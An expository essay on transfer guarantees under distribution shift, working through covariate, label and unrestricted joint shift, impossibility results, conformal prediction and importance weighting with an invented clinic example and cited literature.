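# General joint distribution shift: what can be guaranteed about a model in a new environment

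## What a transfer guarantee claims, and how the joint distribution can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a predictive model and the data people later apply it to. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a spam filter on office mail and then copies its settings to a home computer, where many private messages resemble spam to a filter trained on work mail. The filter's accuracy on office mail carries over to the home mailbox only to the extent that the two mailboxes are alike in the relevant respects, and much of the theory of distribution shift is an attempt to identify those respects.

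### Source, target and risk

A model f takes an input X and predicts an outcome Y. The joint distribution of X and Y gives the probability of every pair of input and outcome. The source, P, is the joint distribution in the environment where developers trained and tested the model. The target, Q, is the joint distribution in the environment where people use it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) uses a running example in which a model predicts heart disease from a patient's age and cholesterol. The source data come from a hospital in Budapest, and the target data come from a hospital in Long Beach, California. The Californian patients are older on average, and a linear classifier fitted to the Hungarian patients performs poorly on them.

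A loss function compares a prediction with the true outcome and returns a number, here between 0 and 1. A model's risk under a distribution is its expected loss under that distribution, so f has a source risk R_P(f) and a target risk R_Q(f). If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate.

An invented clinic makes these quantities small enough to check by hand. Its patients take a test for a marker in the blood, and its model predicts disease (Y = 1) exactly when the marker is present (X = 1). One patient in five has the marker. Of the patients with the marker 90% have the disease, and of those without it 5% do. Multiplying out gives the whole source distribution:

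| | Disease (Y = 1) | No disease (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker (X = 1) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| No marker (X = 0) | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The model is wrong on healthy patients with the marker and on sick patients without it, so its source risk is 0.02 + 0.04, or 6%. Suppose these figures are exact, as if the clinic had unlimited records. Any doubt about the model's risk at another clinic then comes from differences between the clinics, not from a small sample.

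### A bound for every target in a stated set

A transfer guarantee is an upper bound on target risk that holds for every target distribution in a stated set. With 𝒬 for the set and B for the bound, the claim is:

R_Q(f) ≤ B for every Q in 𝒬.

The words "for every" are the first thing to check in such a claim, because a guarantee about the average over possible targets is much weaker. A model with a mean error of 5% across ten clinics could have an error of 50% at one and none at the other nine. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, measures a model by its highest risk over a family of possible environments. He considers averaging instead, but objects on practical grounds that people can seldom write down a probability for each environment and that the resulting integrals are often intractable. He also acknowledges that one very hard environment can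 dominate the maximum, so two models that tie there look equal even if one is worse everywhere else.

A record of past success is even weaker. Low error at five hospitals is five observations, and it bounds the error at a sixth only under an assumption about how the sixth relates to the others.

A restriction defines the set by limiting which targets are possible given P. Widening the set can never lower the smallest valid B. If the set contains only the old clinic, B is 6%. Adding a clinic where the model errs on a fifth of patients raises B to at least 20%, however unlikely that clinic is. A value of B is therefore meaningful only when the set is specified.

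### The case of no change

The smallest useful set contains the source alone. Developers usually set aside some labelled source cases, keep them out of training, and count the model's mistakes on them. If P equals Q, this count gives a valid bound on risk in use. Write R̂ for the average loss on n held-out cases and δ for the acceptable chance that the sample misleads. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

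R_P(f) ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The bound holds because each held-out case is an independent draw whose expected loss is exactly R_P(f), and an average of many independent numbers between 0 and 1 rarely falls far below its expectation. It doesn't depend on the model's inner workings or the shape of P. But the developers must have chosen the model before looking at these cases; if they picked it because it did well on them, the bound fails. Sixty mistakes in 1,000 held-out patients give a bound of 9.9% at δ = 0.05, and the same error rate in 10,000 patients gives 7.2%.

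When Q differs from P, the inequality still holds, but it concerns R_P(f). More source data then narrows the estimate around the old clinic's error, which may differ from the error at the new clinic. In this sense, a held-out source estimate is no longer valid under distribution shift, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) puts it.

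Some guarantees concern a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of α = 0.1, or 90% coverage. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets around an existing model. In a simple version, the analyst scores each held-out case by how badly its true outcome fits the model and finds a cut-off that at least a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. The prediction set for a new case then contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off. At the clinic, suppose the score is one minus the probability of the outcome given the marker result, and the aim is 95% coverage. Healthy patients without the marker score 0.05 and sick patients with it score 0.10. Together they make up only 94% of patients,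 so the cut-off rises to 0.90, the score of healthy patients with the marker. A patient with the marker now gets the set {disease, no disease}, and a patient without it gets {no disease}. Coverage is 100% for patients with the marker and 95% for those without, which averages to 96% over all patients. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out the method's requirement that old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Coverage of at least 1 − α is equivalent to risk of at most α if a miss counts as a loss of 1. Both guarantees also apply to every distribution in a given collection, since *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) defines validity as coverage under all of them.

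### Two ways to factor the joint distribution

To say how Q differs from P, statisticians split the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint distribution can be written as P(X) P(Y|X), the frequency of each input times the probability of each outcome given that input, or as P(Y) P(X|Y), the frequency of each outcome times the probability of each input given that outcome. The proportion of the clinic's patients who are sick and have the marker is 0.20 × 0.90 in one factorization and, after rounding, 0.22 × 0.82 in the other.

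Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same: Q(X) ≠ P(X) and Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). This happens when a clinic receives more referrals of patients with the marker, and 90% of those patients still have the disease. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Under label shift, the frequencies of outcomes change while the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) and Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). An outbreak can cause label shift if the disease becomes more common and the newly sick show the marker as often as the sick did before.

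Conditional shift is a change in the outcome probabilities for a given input, Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). For example, if a laboratory switches to a more sensitive marker test, or doctors lower the threshold at which they diagnose the disease, the same input then corresponds to a different probability of the outcome.

These categories overlap. Suppose an outbreak doubles the clinic's disease rate from 22% to 44%. The two cells of sick patients double to 0.36 and 0.08, and the two cells of healthy patients shrink in proportion to about 0.014 and 0.546. The chance of disease rises from 90% to 96% with the marker and from 5% to 13% without it, so the label shift also causes a conditional shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, remark that one might expect P(Y|X) to stay the same, since what it means to belong to a class has not changed. They also describe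 a case that counts as both covariate shift and label shift. If the inputs of two classes lie in separate intervals, a change in class frequencies alters neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X).

The name of a shift can also depend on which labels people record. Ecologists who estimate plankton populations from photographs often group many species into a few broad classes, and González and colleagues note that growth in a class often comes from a single species within it. This changes the typical appearance of the class, so label shift does not hold for the classes, though it would hold for the species if people had labelled them.

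| Shift | What stays the same | Other names in use | Free numbers at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Outcome probabilities for each input | Population drift | 1 |
| Label shift | Distribution of inputs within each outcome | Prior probability shift, target shift, global drift | 1 |
| Conditional shift, inputs unchanged | Distribution of inputs | Concept shift, concept drift | 2 |
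| Unrestricted joint shift | Nothing | Dataset shift, when no type is given | 3 |

The last column gives the number of quantities needed to fill in another clinic's four cells, given the old clinic's table. The four probabilities must sum to 1, so only three of them can vary freely.

The name a paper gives to a shift is a poor guide to what the paper assumes, so it is safer to rely on the equation. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues surveyed the terms and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which most authors hold fixed. They limit covariate shift to problems where the input causes the outcome, as in credit card fraud, and label shift to problems where the outcome causes the input, as when a disease produces symptoms. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) uses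 "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y).

Under unrestricted joint shift, Q can be any joint distribution, regardless of P. Moreno-Torres and colleagues included shifts in which both factors change only for completeness, because they considered these shifts rarer than the others and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Their claim about rarity is doubtful, since a second hospital may well have older patients, different equipment and different diagnostic habits all at once. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) also reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are insufficient for common tasks. Tasche's framework for "general joint distribution shift" still requires that any event with probability zero in the source also have probability zero in the target.

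### What the analyst knows and what the analyst wants

A guarantee depends on the available data as well as the kind of shift. With only labelled source data, the analyst knows nothing about Q beyond what the restriction provides. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies this situation with several source environments and notes that one must then assume some statistical regularity also holds in the new environment.

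Often the analyst also has unlabelled target inputs. A new clinic can run the marker test on everyone in a week, while diagnoses may take months. The test results show Q(X), and so whether the mix of inputs has changed, but not the outcomes. Most of the literature on domain adaptation, which studies how to fit a model to a target, works in this setting. Tasche adds a variant in which the analyst knows Q(X) and Q(Y) separately but not their joint distribution. The clinic might get the marker rate from its laboratory and the disease rate from a public registry, which would leave unknown one of the three numbers needed to determine the joint distribution.

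Having some labels from the target helps more than any number of unlabelled inputs. If the labelled patients are a random sample of the target, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly, with Q in place of P, and requires no assumption about how the clinics differ. But Garg and colleagues call fresh target labels prohibitively expensive and time-consuming to collect, especially when the target keeps changing.

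The analyst may want either to bound the risk of a fixed model f under Q or to use the available data to learn a new f that does well on the target. Results on learning often limit only the gap between the chosen model's risk and that of the best model in some class. Kouw and Loog present a bound of this kind for a classifier trained on the source. If the best model in the class errs on 30% of target cases, a guaranteed gap of at most 2 percentage points still allows an error rate of 32%. Someone who has to approve a particular model for use needs a bound on that model's own risk.

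The old clinic's model now goes to a new clinic, which has tested its patients for the marker and found it in half of them, against a fifth at the old clinic. It has no diagnoses yet. The model will mark half of these patients as sick, and its error there is

0.5 × Q(Y = 0|X = 1) + 0.5 × Q(Y = 1|X = 0).

At the old clinic, the corresponding rates were 10% and 5%. The new clinic's marker results determine the two weights of 0.5 but neither of the rates there, so the error at the new clinic can't be determined without a restriction on Q.

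## Why no bound survives unrestricted change

If Q can be any joint distribution, each of the new clinic's two unknown rates can take any value from 0 to 1, so the model's error there can be anything from 0% to 100%. Neither source data nor unlabelled target data narrows that range.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that at the new clinic every patient with the marker is sick and every patient without it is healthy. The model then makes no mistakes. If instead every patient with the marker is healthy and every patient without it is sick, the model is wrong about everyone.

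| | Matching world | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, disease | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marker, no disease | 0 | 0.5 |
| No marker, disease | 0 | 0.5 |
| No marker, no disease | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patients with the marker | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with the disease | 50% | 50% |
| Model's error | 0% | 100% |

The analyst has the old clinic's table and the new clinic's marker results, which are the same in both worlds. A bound that holds in both worlds must be at least 100%.

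The argument works for any fixed classifier f, any source P and any distribution of target inputs, provided there are at least two possible outcomes. Let Y always equal f(X) in one target distribution and always differ from f(X) in another. Unrestricted joint shift allows both, since it allows any joint distribution of X and Y. The target risks are 0 and 1, so the smallest valid B is 1. Mixing the two distributions in different proportions produces every error rate in between.

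Allowing a bound computed from data to fail 5% of the time barely helps. The matching and reversed worlds generate any given collection of labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs with the same probability, so the computed bound has the same distribution in both. In the reversed world, where the model is always wrong, the bound holds only when it equals 100%, so it must equal 100% at least 95% of the time. It then equals 100% just as often in the matching world, where the model is perfect. Another million marker tests would make the estimate of the marker rate more precise but would not change this result.

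Seeing no change in the inputs doesn't help either. If the new clinic had found the marker in 20% of its patients, as the old one did, the disease could still match the marker or reverse it. Tasche makes what he calls a rather strong assumption, that anything impossible in the source is also impossible in the target. This doesn't help at the clinic, because all four combinations of marker and disease occur at the old clinic, so both worlds satisfy the assumption.

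Information about target outcomes can narrow the range. If a public registry put the new clinic's disease rate at 22%, that would rule out both worlds in the table, and the error would have to lie between 28% and 72%. If the registry put the rate at 50%, both worlds would remain possible.

An ordinary clerical difference can come close to producing the reversed world. Suppose the new laboratory records 0 when the marker is present and 1 when it is absent, while the relationship between the marker and the disease stays the same. The model then classifies patients with the marker as healthy, although 90% of them are sick, and classifies the others as sick, although 95% of them are healthy. Its error rate is 92.5%.

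### Training another model does not help

The reversed world depends on the model, so a developer might try to escape it by training a new classifier for the new clinic. Take any target distribution with two outcomes, and a flipped version in which every sick patient is healthy and every healthy patient is sick. A classifier h that is right about a patient in one world is wrong about the same patient in the other. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

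R_original(h) + R_flipped(h) = 1,

and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The developer has the same data in both worlds and can't choose one classifier for the original and another for the flipped version. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) contains a similar pairing: for every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" distribution on the test points where it does badly.

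The expected errors in the two worlds still add up to 1 if h is randomised. If h predicts disease with a probability that depends on the marker, its chance of a mistake on each patient in the flipped world is one minus its chance in the original, because the random draw is independent of which world is real.

Predicting with a fair coin gives an error rate of exactly 50% under every target distribution, while the worst case for any deterministic classifier is 100%. But the coin ignores the marker, so using it at the old clinic would raise the error from 6% to 50%. Using the model for a random half of patients and the coin for the rest gives a worst-case error of 75% and an error of 28% at the old clinic. With K possible outcomes, a uniform random guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, and no classifier has a lower worst-case error.

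### When the data determine a model's accuracy

Garg and colleagues ask what an analyst who fully knows P and the target inputs would need to calculate target accuracy exactly. According to their Proposition 1, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identified if and only if Q(Y|X) is identified.

An analyst who knows how often each input occurs in the target and how likely each outcome is for that input can calculate the model's error rate. But suppose two candidates for Q(Y|X) fit everything the analyst knows and differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever the first candidate gives a higher probability of disease than the second, and "sick" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier makes more mistakes under the first candidate than under the second, so the available information doesn't determine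 its accuracy.

For example, suppose half of the new clinic's patients have the marker. The analyst knows that 90% of them are sick, but can't tell whether the disease rate among the others is 5% or 15%. The clinic's model calls patients with the marker sick and the others healthy, so its overall error is 7.5% if that rate is 5% and 12.5% if it is 15%.

The qualifier "any classifier at all" is needed because the accuracy of a particular classifier can be known even when Q(Y|X) is not. For example, a model that calls every patient healthy has an error rate equal to the disease rate, which a registry could supply without anyone knowing which patients are sick.

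Garg and colleagues conclude that, without target labels, identifying a model's accuracy on a new population is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for that population. Their result concerns exact accuracy, however, and a bound requires less. If the analyst could justify assuming that neither of the old clinic's error rates more than doubles at the new clinic, the error there would be at most 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, even though many candidates for Q(Y|X) would remain.

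So no method of estimating accuracy from such data works for every kind of shift. The model's error at the new clinic is 7.5% if the clinics differ by covariate shift and 11.9% if they differ by label shift. The data are the same in both cases, so a method gives the same estimate in both and can be right in at most one.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with inputs drawn from two bell curves. Their claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier is too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. With the correct sign, two terms can cancel for some classifiers. The corollary still holds, since it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

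### The cost for prediction sets

A prediction set can avoid mistakes by listing more outcomes. For example, a rule that always returns {disease, no disease} is never wrong. The impossibility result therefore takes a different form here. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies how large the sets must be to meet a coverage target within each class. If the target is 95%, at least 95% of sick patients must get a set that contains "disease", and at least 95% of healthy patients must get one that contains "no disease".

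Their Proposition 2 compares two worlds with the same target inputs. In the clinic version, half of the patients with the marker are sick in both worlds. Nobody without the marker is sick in the narrow world, while everyone without it is sick in the broad world. The disease rate is 25% in the narrow world and 75% in the broad one, where two thirds of the sick patients have no marker.

Consider a rule that uses no target labels and must achieve its coverage in both worlds:

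1. In the broad world, listing "disease" for every patient with the marker covers only a third of the sick.
2. To reach 95%, the rule must also list "disease" for at least 92.5% of patients without the marker, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.925 = 0.95.
3. The rule has the same data in the narrow world, so it lists "disease" just as often there.
4. In the narrow world all patients without the marker are healthy, and every one of those listings is unnecessary.

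Half of all patients have no marker, so the rule returns at least 0.46 unnecessary outcomes per patient in the narrow world. In general, let m be the share of inputs in the region where the worlds disagree about a class, θ the share of that class found there in the broad world, and 1 − α the required coverage. The average set in the narrow world then exceeds the smallest that would suffice there by at least

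β = m(θ − α)/θ.

The bound also covers randomised rules, because a rule's random choices have the same distribution in both worlds. Han and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation. All 180 pairs of label-free outputs were identical across the two worlds, and the calculated cost matched the formula to within 0.0058. The simulation tests the construction but does not show how often such worlds occur.

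Many conformal methods choose a cut-off score for each class. In the same example, with the score used earlier (one minus the old clinic's probability of the outcome), "disease" scores 0.10 for patients with the marker and 0.95 for those without it. The correct cut-off for "disease" is 0.10 in the narrow world and 0.95 in the broad one. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine which cut-off is needed, but target labels would be.

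### Guarantees that hold because they are empty

Some guarantees do hold for every target distribution, but they say little or nothing about the model.

| Guarantee | Why it always holds | What the clinic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 100% | No error rate can be higher | No information |
| Set that contains the true outcome | The set lists every outcome | No diagnosis confirmed or ruled out |
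| No wrong answers | The model never answers | Doctors diagnose every patient themselves |
| Error of exactly 50% | A coin decides between two outcomes | A prediction unrelated to the marker |
| Coverage of exactly 95% | The set lists every outcome for a random 95% of patients and is empty for the rest | Sets unrelated to the patient |

A trivial guarantee can also be part of a useful method. When Han and colleagues have too few target labels for a class, their procedure sets the cut-off for that class to infinity, so every prediction set includes it. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the class's inclusion is uninformative. Reporting coverage without the size of the sets would hide this.

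Any correct bound below 100% for a fixed classifier must rest on an assumption that excludes the reversed world. If a reader can't find such an assumption, the proof probably relies on an unstated one, or the bound is really on source risk.

### How often models actually fail

None of this implies that models usually fail in new environments. Garg and colleagues, who prove that no method can estimate target accuracy in general, also propose one that often works. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, finds the confidence level at which the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error rate. It then estimates target error as the share of unlabelled target cases below that same level. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points under natural changes in how people collected the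 pictures. When the target contained kinds of objects absent from the training data, such as new subtypes of a known category, the average miss ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets.

Han and colleagues found similarly mixed results for prediction sets. They used source data to calibrate models that recognise human actions, aiming for 90% coverage. When the camera view changed, average coverage was 92%. On a separate dataset recorded with a different sensor, it fell to 50%, and the worst-covered action had zero coverage. They report that they could not have predicted from the source cut-offs alone whether coverage would hold or fall.

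These experiments are evidence that some real shifts preserve enough structure for an estimate to be accurate. But at the clinic, any estimate based only on marker results would be the same in the matching world and the reversed one. An analyst who uses past successes to support a guarantee has to say what structure those cases shared and why the new clinic shares it too.

### Calling the worst case unlikely

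To dismiss the reversed world as too improbable to matter, the analyst needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible targets. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance that the old disease rates for each marker result still hold and a 1% chance that the world is reversed. The expected error at the new clinic is then 0.99 × 7.5% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 8.4%. This may be a sensible basis for a decision, but it is an average over possible targets and depends on the analyst's choice of 99%.

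Source data and unlabeled target inputs can't correct a mistaken prior about the target labels. Any two worlds with the same source distribution and the same distribution of target inputs make the data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. A prior is therefore also a restriction, stated as probabilities instead of a list of permitted targets, and it needs justification like any other restriction.

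The uniform prior, which favours no world over another, does not avoid this. David Wolpert used it in the 1990s to prove what became known as the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the days before. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any guessing rule is right every day in one history, wrong once in three others, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the last, so its average error is 1/2.

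Suppose the marker result fully determines the disease at the new clinic. There are then four possibilities: the disease matches the marker (0% model error), reverses it (100%), affects everyone (50%) or affects no one (50%). If all four are equally likely, the model's average error is 50%, the same as for any other deterministic model, so the old clinic's 6% error rate is irrelevant.

Critics object that the uniform prior assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who observed that such a prior describes a universe in which learning is impossible, since past cases carry no information about unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert gives no good reason to adopt this prior, or even to suppose that some objective distribution generates learning problems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies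 that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and does not advocate it. He thinks anyone who defends an algorithm has to argue for a particular distribution that favours it, because saying that the real world is non-uniform isn't enough.

The criticism of the uniform prior is persuasive, but it doesn't affect the two-world proof, which uses no prior. That proof concerns the largest error over the permitted targets, so one permitted target with a large error is enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also keep a version of the theorem without the prior: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well.

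Wolpert's theorem concerns inputs that are missing from the training data, whereas under unrestricted joint shift there is no guarantee even for inputs the model was trained on, because their outcomes may have changed. The new clinic's patients with the marker may all be healthy, no matter how many patients with the marker the old clinic has seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, where a model is a set of hypotheses that expresses the user's assumptions. Learning theory can justify an algorithm relative to that set, by proving that the algorithm does well whichever member is true or that it comes close to the best member. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no choice of the set has an absolute justification. A transfer guarantee is likewise conditional on 𝒬, and the choice of 𝒬 needs its own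 defence.

That defence can rest on assumptions about the particular case instead of a general principle that the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that every inductive inference needs an assumption, but not always the same one. The clinic's analyst might argue that both laboratories use the same test kit and code its results the same way, and that both groups of doctors use the same diagnostic criteria. These claims need evidence too, and that evidence will rest on further assumptions, so the problem of induction remains. But the analyst can call the new laboratory and ask how it codes a positive result, and the answer could rule out a reversal that no number of further marker results would reveal.

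## Assuming that part of the joint distribution stays fixed

Suppose the new laboratory confirms that it uses the same test kit and codes a positive result the same way. This rules out labels reversed by clerical error, but the analyst still can't estimate the model's error. One way to estimate it is to assume that one factor of the joint distribution is the same at both clinics. The analyst can then get the fixed factor from the old clinic's records and use the new clinic's marker results to find how the other factor has changed.

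### Reweighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the disease rate for each marker result is the same at both clinics. Write p and q for probabilities under the source and the target. The target risk is then an average over source cases:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) q(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) [q(x)/p(x)] loss(f(x), y)

= E_P[(q(X)/p(X)) loss(f(X), Y)].

The second line replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x), which the covariate shift assumption allows. The third multiplies and divides by p(x). The factor w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio of the inputs, and statisticians call the method importance weighting.

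Half of the patients at the new clinic have the marker, compared with a fifth at the old one, so the weight w is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for patients with the marker and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the others. Suppose that among 1,000 held-out patients at the old clinic, the model wrongly classifies 20 with the marker as sick and 40 without it as healthy. The weighted error is (20 × 2.5 + 40 × 0.625)/1,000, or 7.5%.

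Hoeffding's inequality turns this estimate into a transfer guarantee. The weighted losses lie between 0 and 2.5, so the margin is 2.5 times as wide as before. With δ = 0.05, the error at the new clinic is at most 17.2% for 1,000 held-out patients, and at most 10.6% for 10,000 patients with the same mistake rates. The guarantee holds for every target that has this marker rate and the old disease rate for each marker result.

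Covariate shift is plausible when the inputs alone determine which cases enter the data, for example when doctors refer patients to the new clinic only because of their marker result. Tasche notes that in some applications of this kind covariate shift is the only reasonable assumption. He also describes a motor insurer that predicts next year's claims from the type of vehicle and the policyholder's age and region. It seems natural to assume that the distribution of claim sizes for a given kind of policyholder will stay the same next year.

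The assumption can fail because of a variable left out of the model. Suppose that one in six of the old clinic's patients without the marker is older, and that 20% of these older patients and 2% of the younger ones are sick, which gives the overall rate of 5%. If half of the patients without the marker at the new clinic are older, 11% of them are sick. The model's error there is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 11% = 10.5%, so the reweighted estimate of 7.5% is too low. The disease rate for each combination of marker and age is the same at both clinics, so adding age to the inputs would restore covariate shift. But each added input divides the source data more finely, which makes it more likely that some kinds of target patient are rare or missing in the source data.

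### Overlap and the cost of large ratios

The derivation divides by p(x), so every input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose the test gives an unreadable result for 10% of the new clinic's patients, which never happened at the old clinic, and the rest divide evenly between marker and no marker. Reweighting covers 90% of patients, who contribute 0.9 × 7.5% = 6.75% to the error. The source data contain no information about the other 10%, so the model could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. The total error therefore lies between 6.75% and 16.75%. The upper end is a valid bound, equal to the reweighted part plus the share of target patients whose inputs never occur in the source.

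Inputs that are rare in the source cause a milder form of the same problem. If only 1% of the old clinic's patients had the marker, 1,000 records would contain about ten of them, and each would have a weight of 50. Half of the estimate for the new clinic would then depend on ten people. A common rule of thumb expresses the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

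In this case 1,000 records are worth about 40. With the original marker rate of 20%, they are worth 640.

The formula is a heuristic, and rigorous bounds can be much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. These figures imply that the region contains about one source case in 2,000, and that the formula gives an effective sample size about five sixths of the actual one. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the held-out set were about 21 times smaller than it is.

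The analyst usually has to estimate the ratio as well. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a common method of pooling source and target inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's odds that an input came from the target are proportional to the density ratio. With 1,000 patients from each clinic, 200 from the old clinic and 500 from the new one have the marker, so the odds for patients with the marker are 2.5. For patients without it, the odds are 500 to 800, or 0.625.

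If the inputs were X-ray images instead of a single marker, hardly any would occur twice, and the estimated ratio would depend heavily on the classifier. When Tibshirani and colleagues used a random forest on data with five input variables, it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that a case came from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Knowing where the change comes from can make the ratio easier to estimate. Their example is a model that predicts life expectancy from genetic measurements. If only the mix of ancestries differs between source and target, the ratio depends on ancestry alone, and the analyst can ignore thousands of genetic variables when estimating it.

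Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee that source labels and unlabelled target inputs are enough to learn a model for the target environment. Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results for this setting whose assumptions include covariate shift.

### Weighted prediction sets

Tibshirani and colleagues apply the same weights to conformal prediction. Each held-out score gets a weight proportional to the density ratio at its input. The new patient also gets a weight, which the method places on an infinitely bad score because her outcome is unknown. The analyst scales the weights to sum to 1 and sets the cut-off at the smallest score where the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

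With plenty of records, the 95% cut-off from the earlier example is 0.90 at both clinics, but weighting changes the cut-off when the aim is 93%. At the old clinic, 94% of patients score 0.10 or less, so the cut-off is 0.10 and each patient gets a single predicted outcome. At the new clinic, the weighted share of these scores is only 92.5%, so the cut-off rises to 0.90, patients with the marker get both outcomes, and coverage is 97.5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, in general, weighting raises the cut-off when difficult inputs become more common and lowers it when easy inputs do.

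*KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem behind the method. The theorem assumes covariate shift, that the target support lies inside the source support, and that the weights equal the true density ratio. Under these assumptions, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of held-out cases, but the sets may be uninformative. With ten held-out patients, two of whom have the marker, a new patient with the marker accounts for 2.5/12.5, or 20%, of the total weight. This is more than the allowed miss rate of 7%, so the cut-off is infinite and her set contains every outcome.

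The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that aiming for somewhat higher coverage than needed gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the held-out set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aerofoils, with a coverage target of 90%. They created the shift by resampling test cases with chosen weights, so covariate shift held by construction and they knew the true ratio. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio brought average coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios brought it to 91.0%. With weighting, coverage varied more from split to split than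 ordinary conformal prediction's coverage did without the shift. The smaller effective sample explains the extra variation, because the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction varied by almost the same amount when its held-out set was cut to the effective sample size. The experiment shows that the correction works when covariate shift holds, but not how often real shifts are of this kind.

### Outcome frequencies under label shift

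*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with a model trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. The obvious explanation is an outbreak. Label shift is a natural assumption here, because an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but may not change how it looks on an X-ray. The assumption also suits image classifiers trained on equal numbers of each class but used where some classes are more common than others.

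The analyst can't see the new outcome frequencies, but the model's predictions reveal them. A prediction depends only on X, and under label shift the distribution of X within each outcome is fixed. So the model calls the same share of sick patients sick at both clinics, and the same share of healthy patients. At the old clinic these shares are 0.18/0.22 = 81.8% and 0.02/0.78 = 2.6%. If θ is the disease rate at the new clinic, where the model calls half of the patients sick, then

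0.5 = 0.818 θ + 0.026 (1 − θ),

and θ is 59.9%. The model misses 18.2% of the sick and wrongly flags 2.6% of the healthy, so its error is 0.599 × 18.2% + 0.401 × 2.6%, or 11.9%.

With K possible outcomes there are K equations of this type. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the source probability that the model predicts i and the true outcome is j. Let μ list the frequencies of the model's predictions in the target, and let w(j) = q(j)/p(j) be the ratio of outcome frequencies. Then

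μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ,

and the target risk is E_P[w(Y) loss(f(X), Y)]. At the clinic w is 2.72 for the sick and 0.515 for the healthy. The weighted error is 0.04 × 2.72 + 0.02 × 0.515, again 11.9%.

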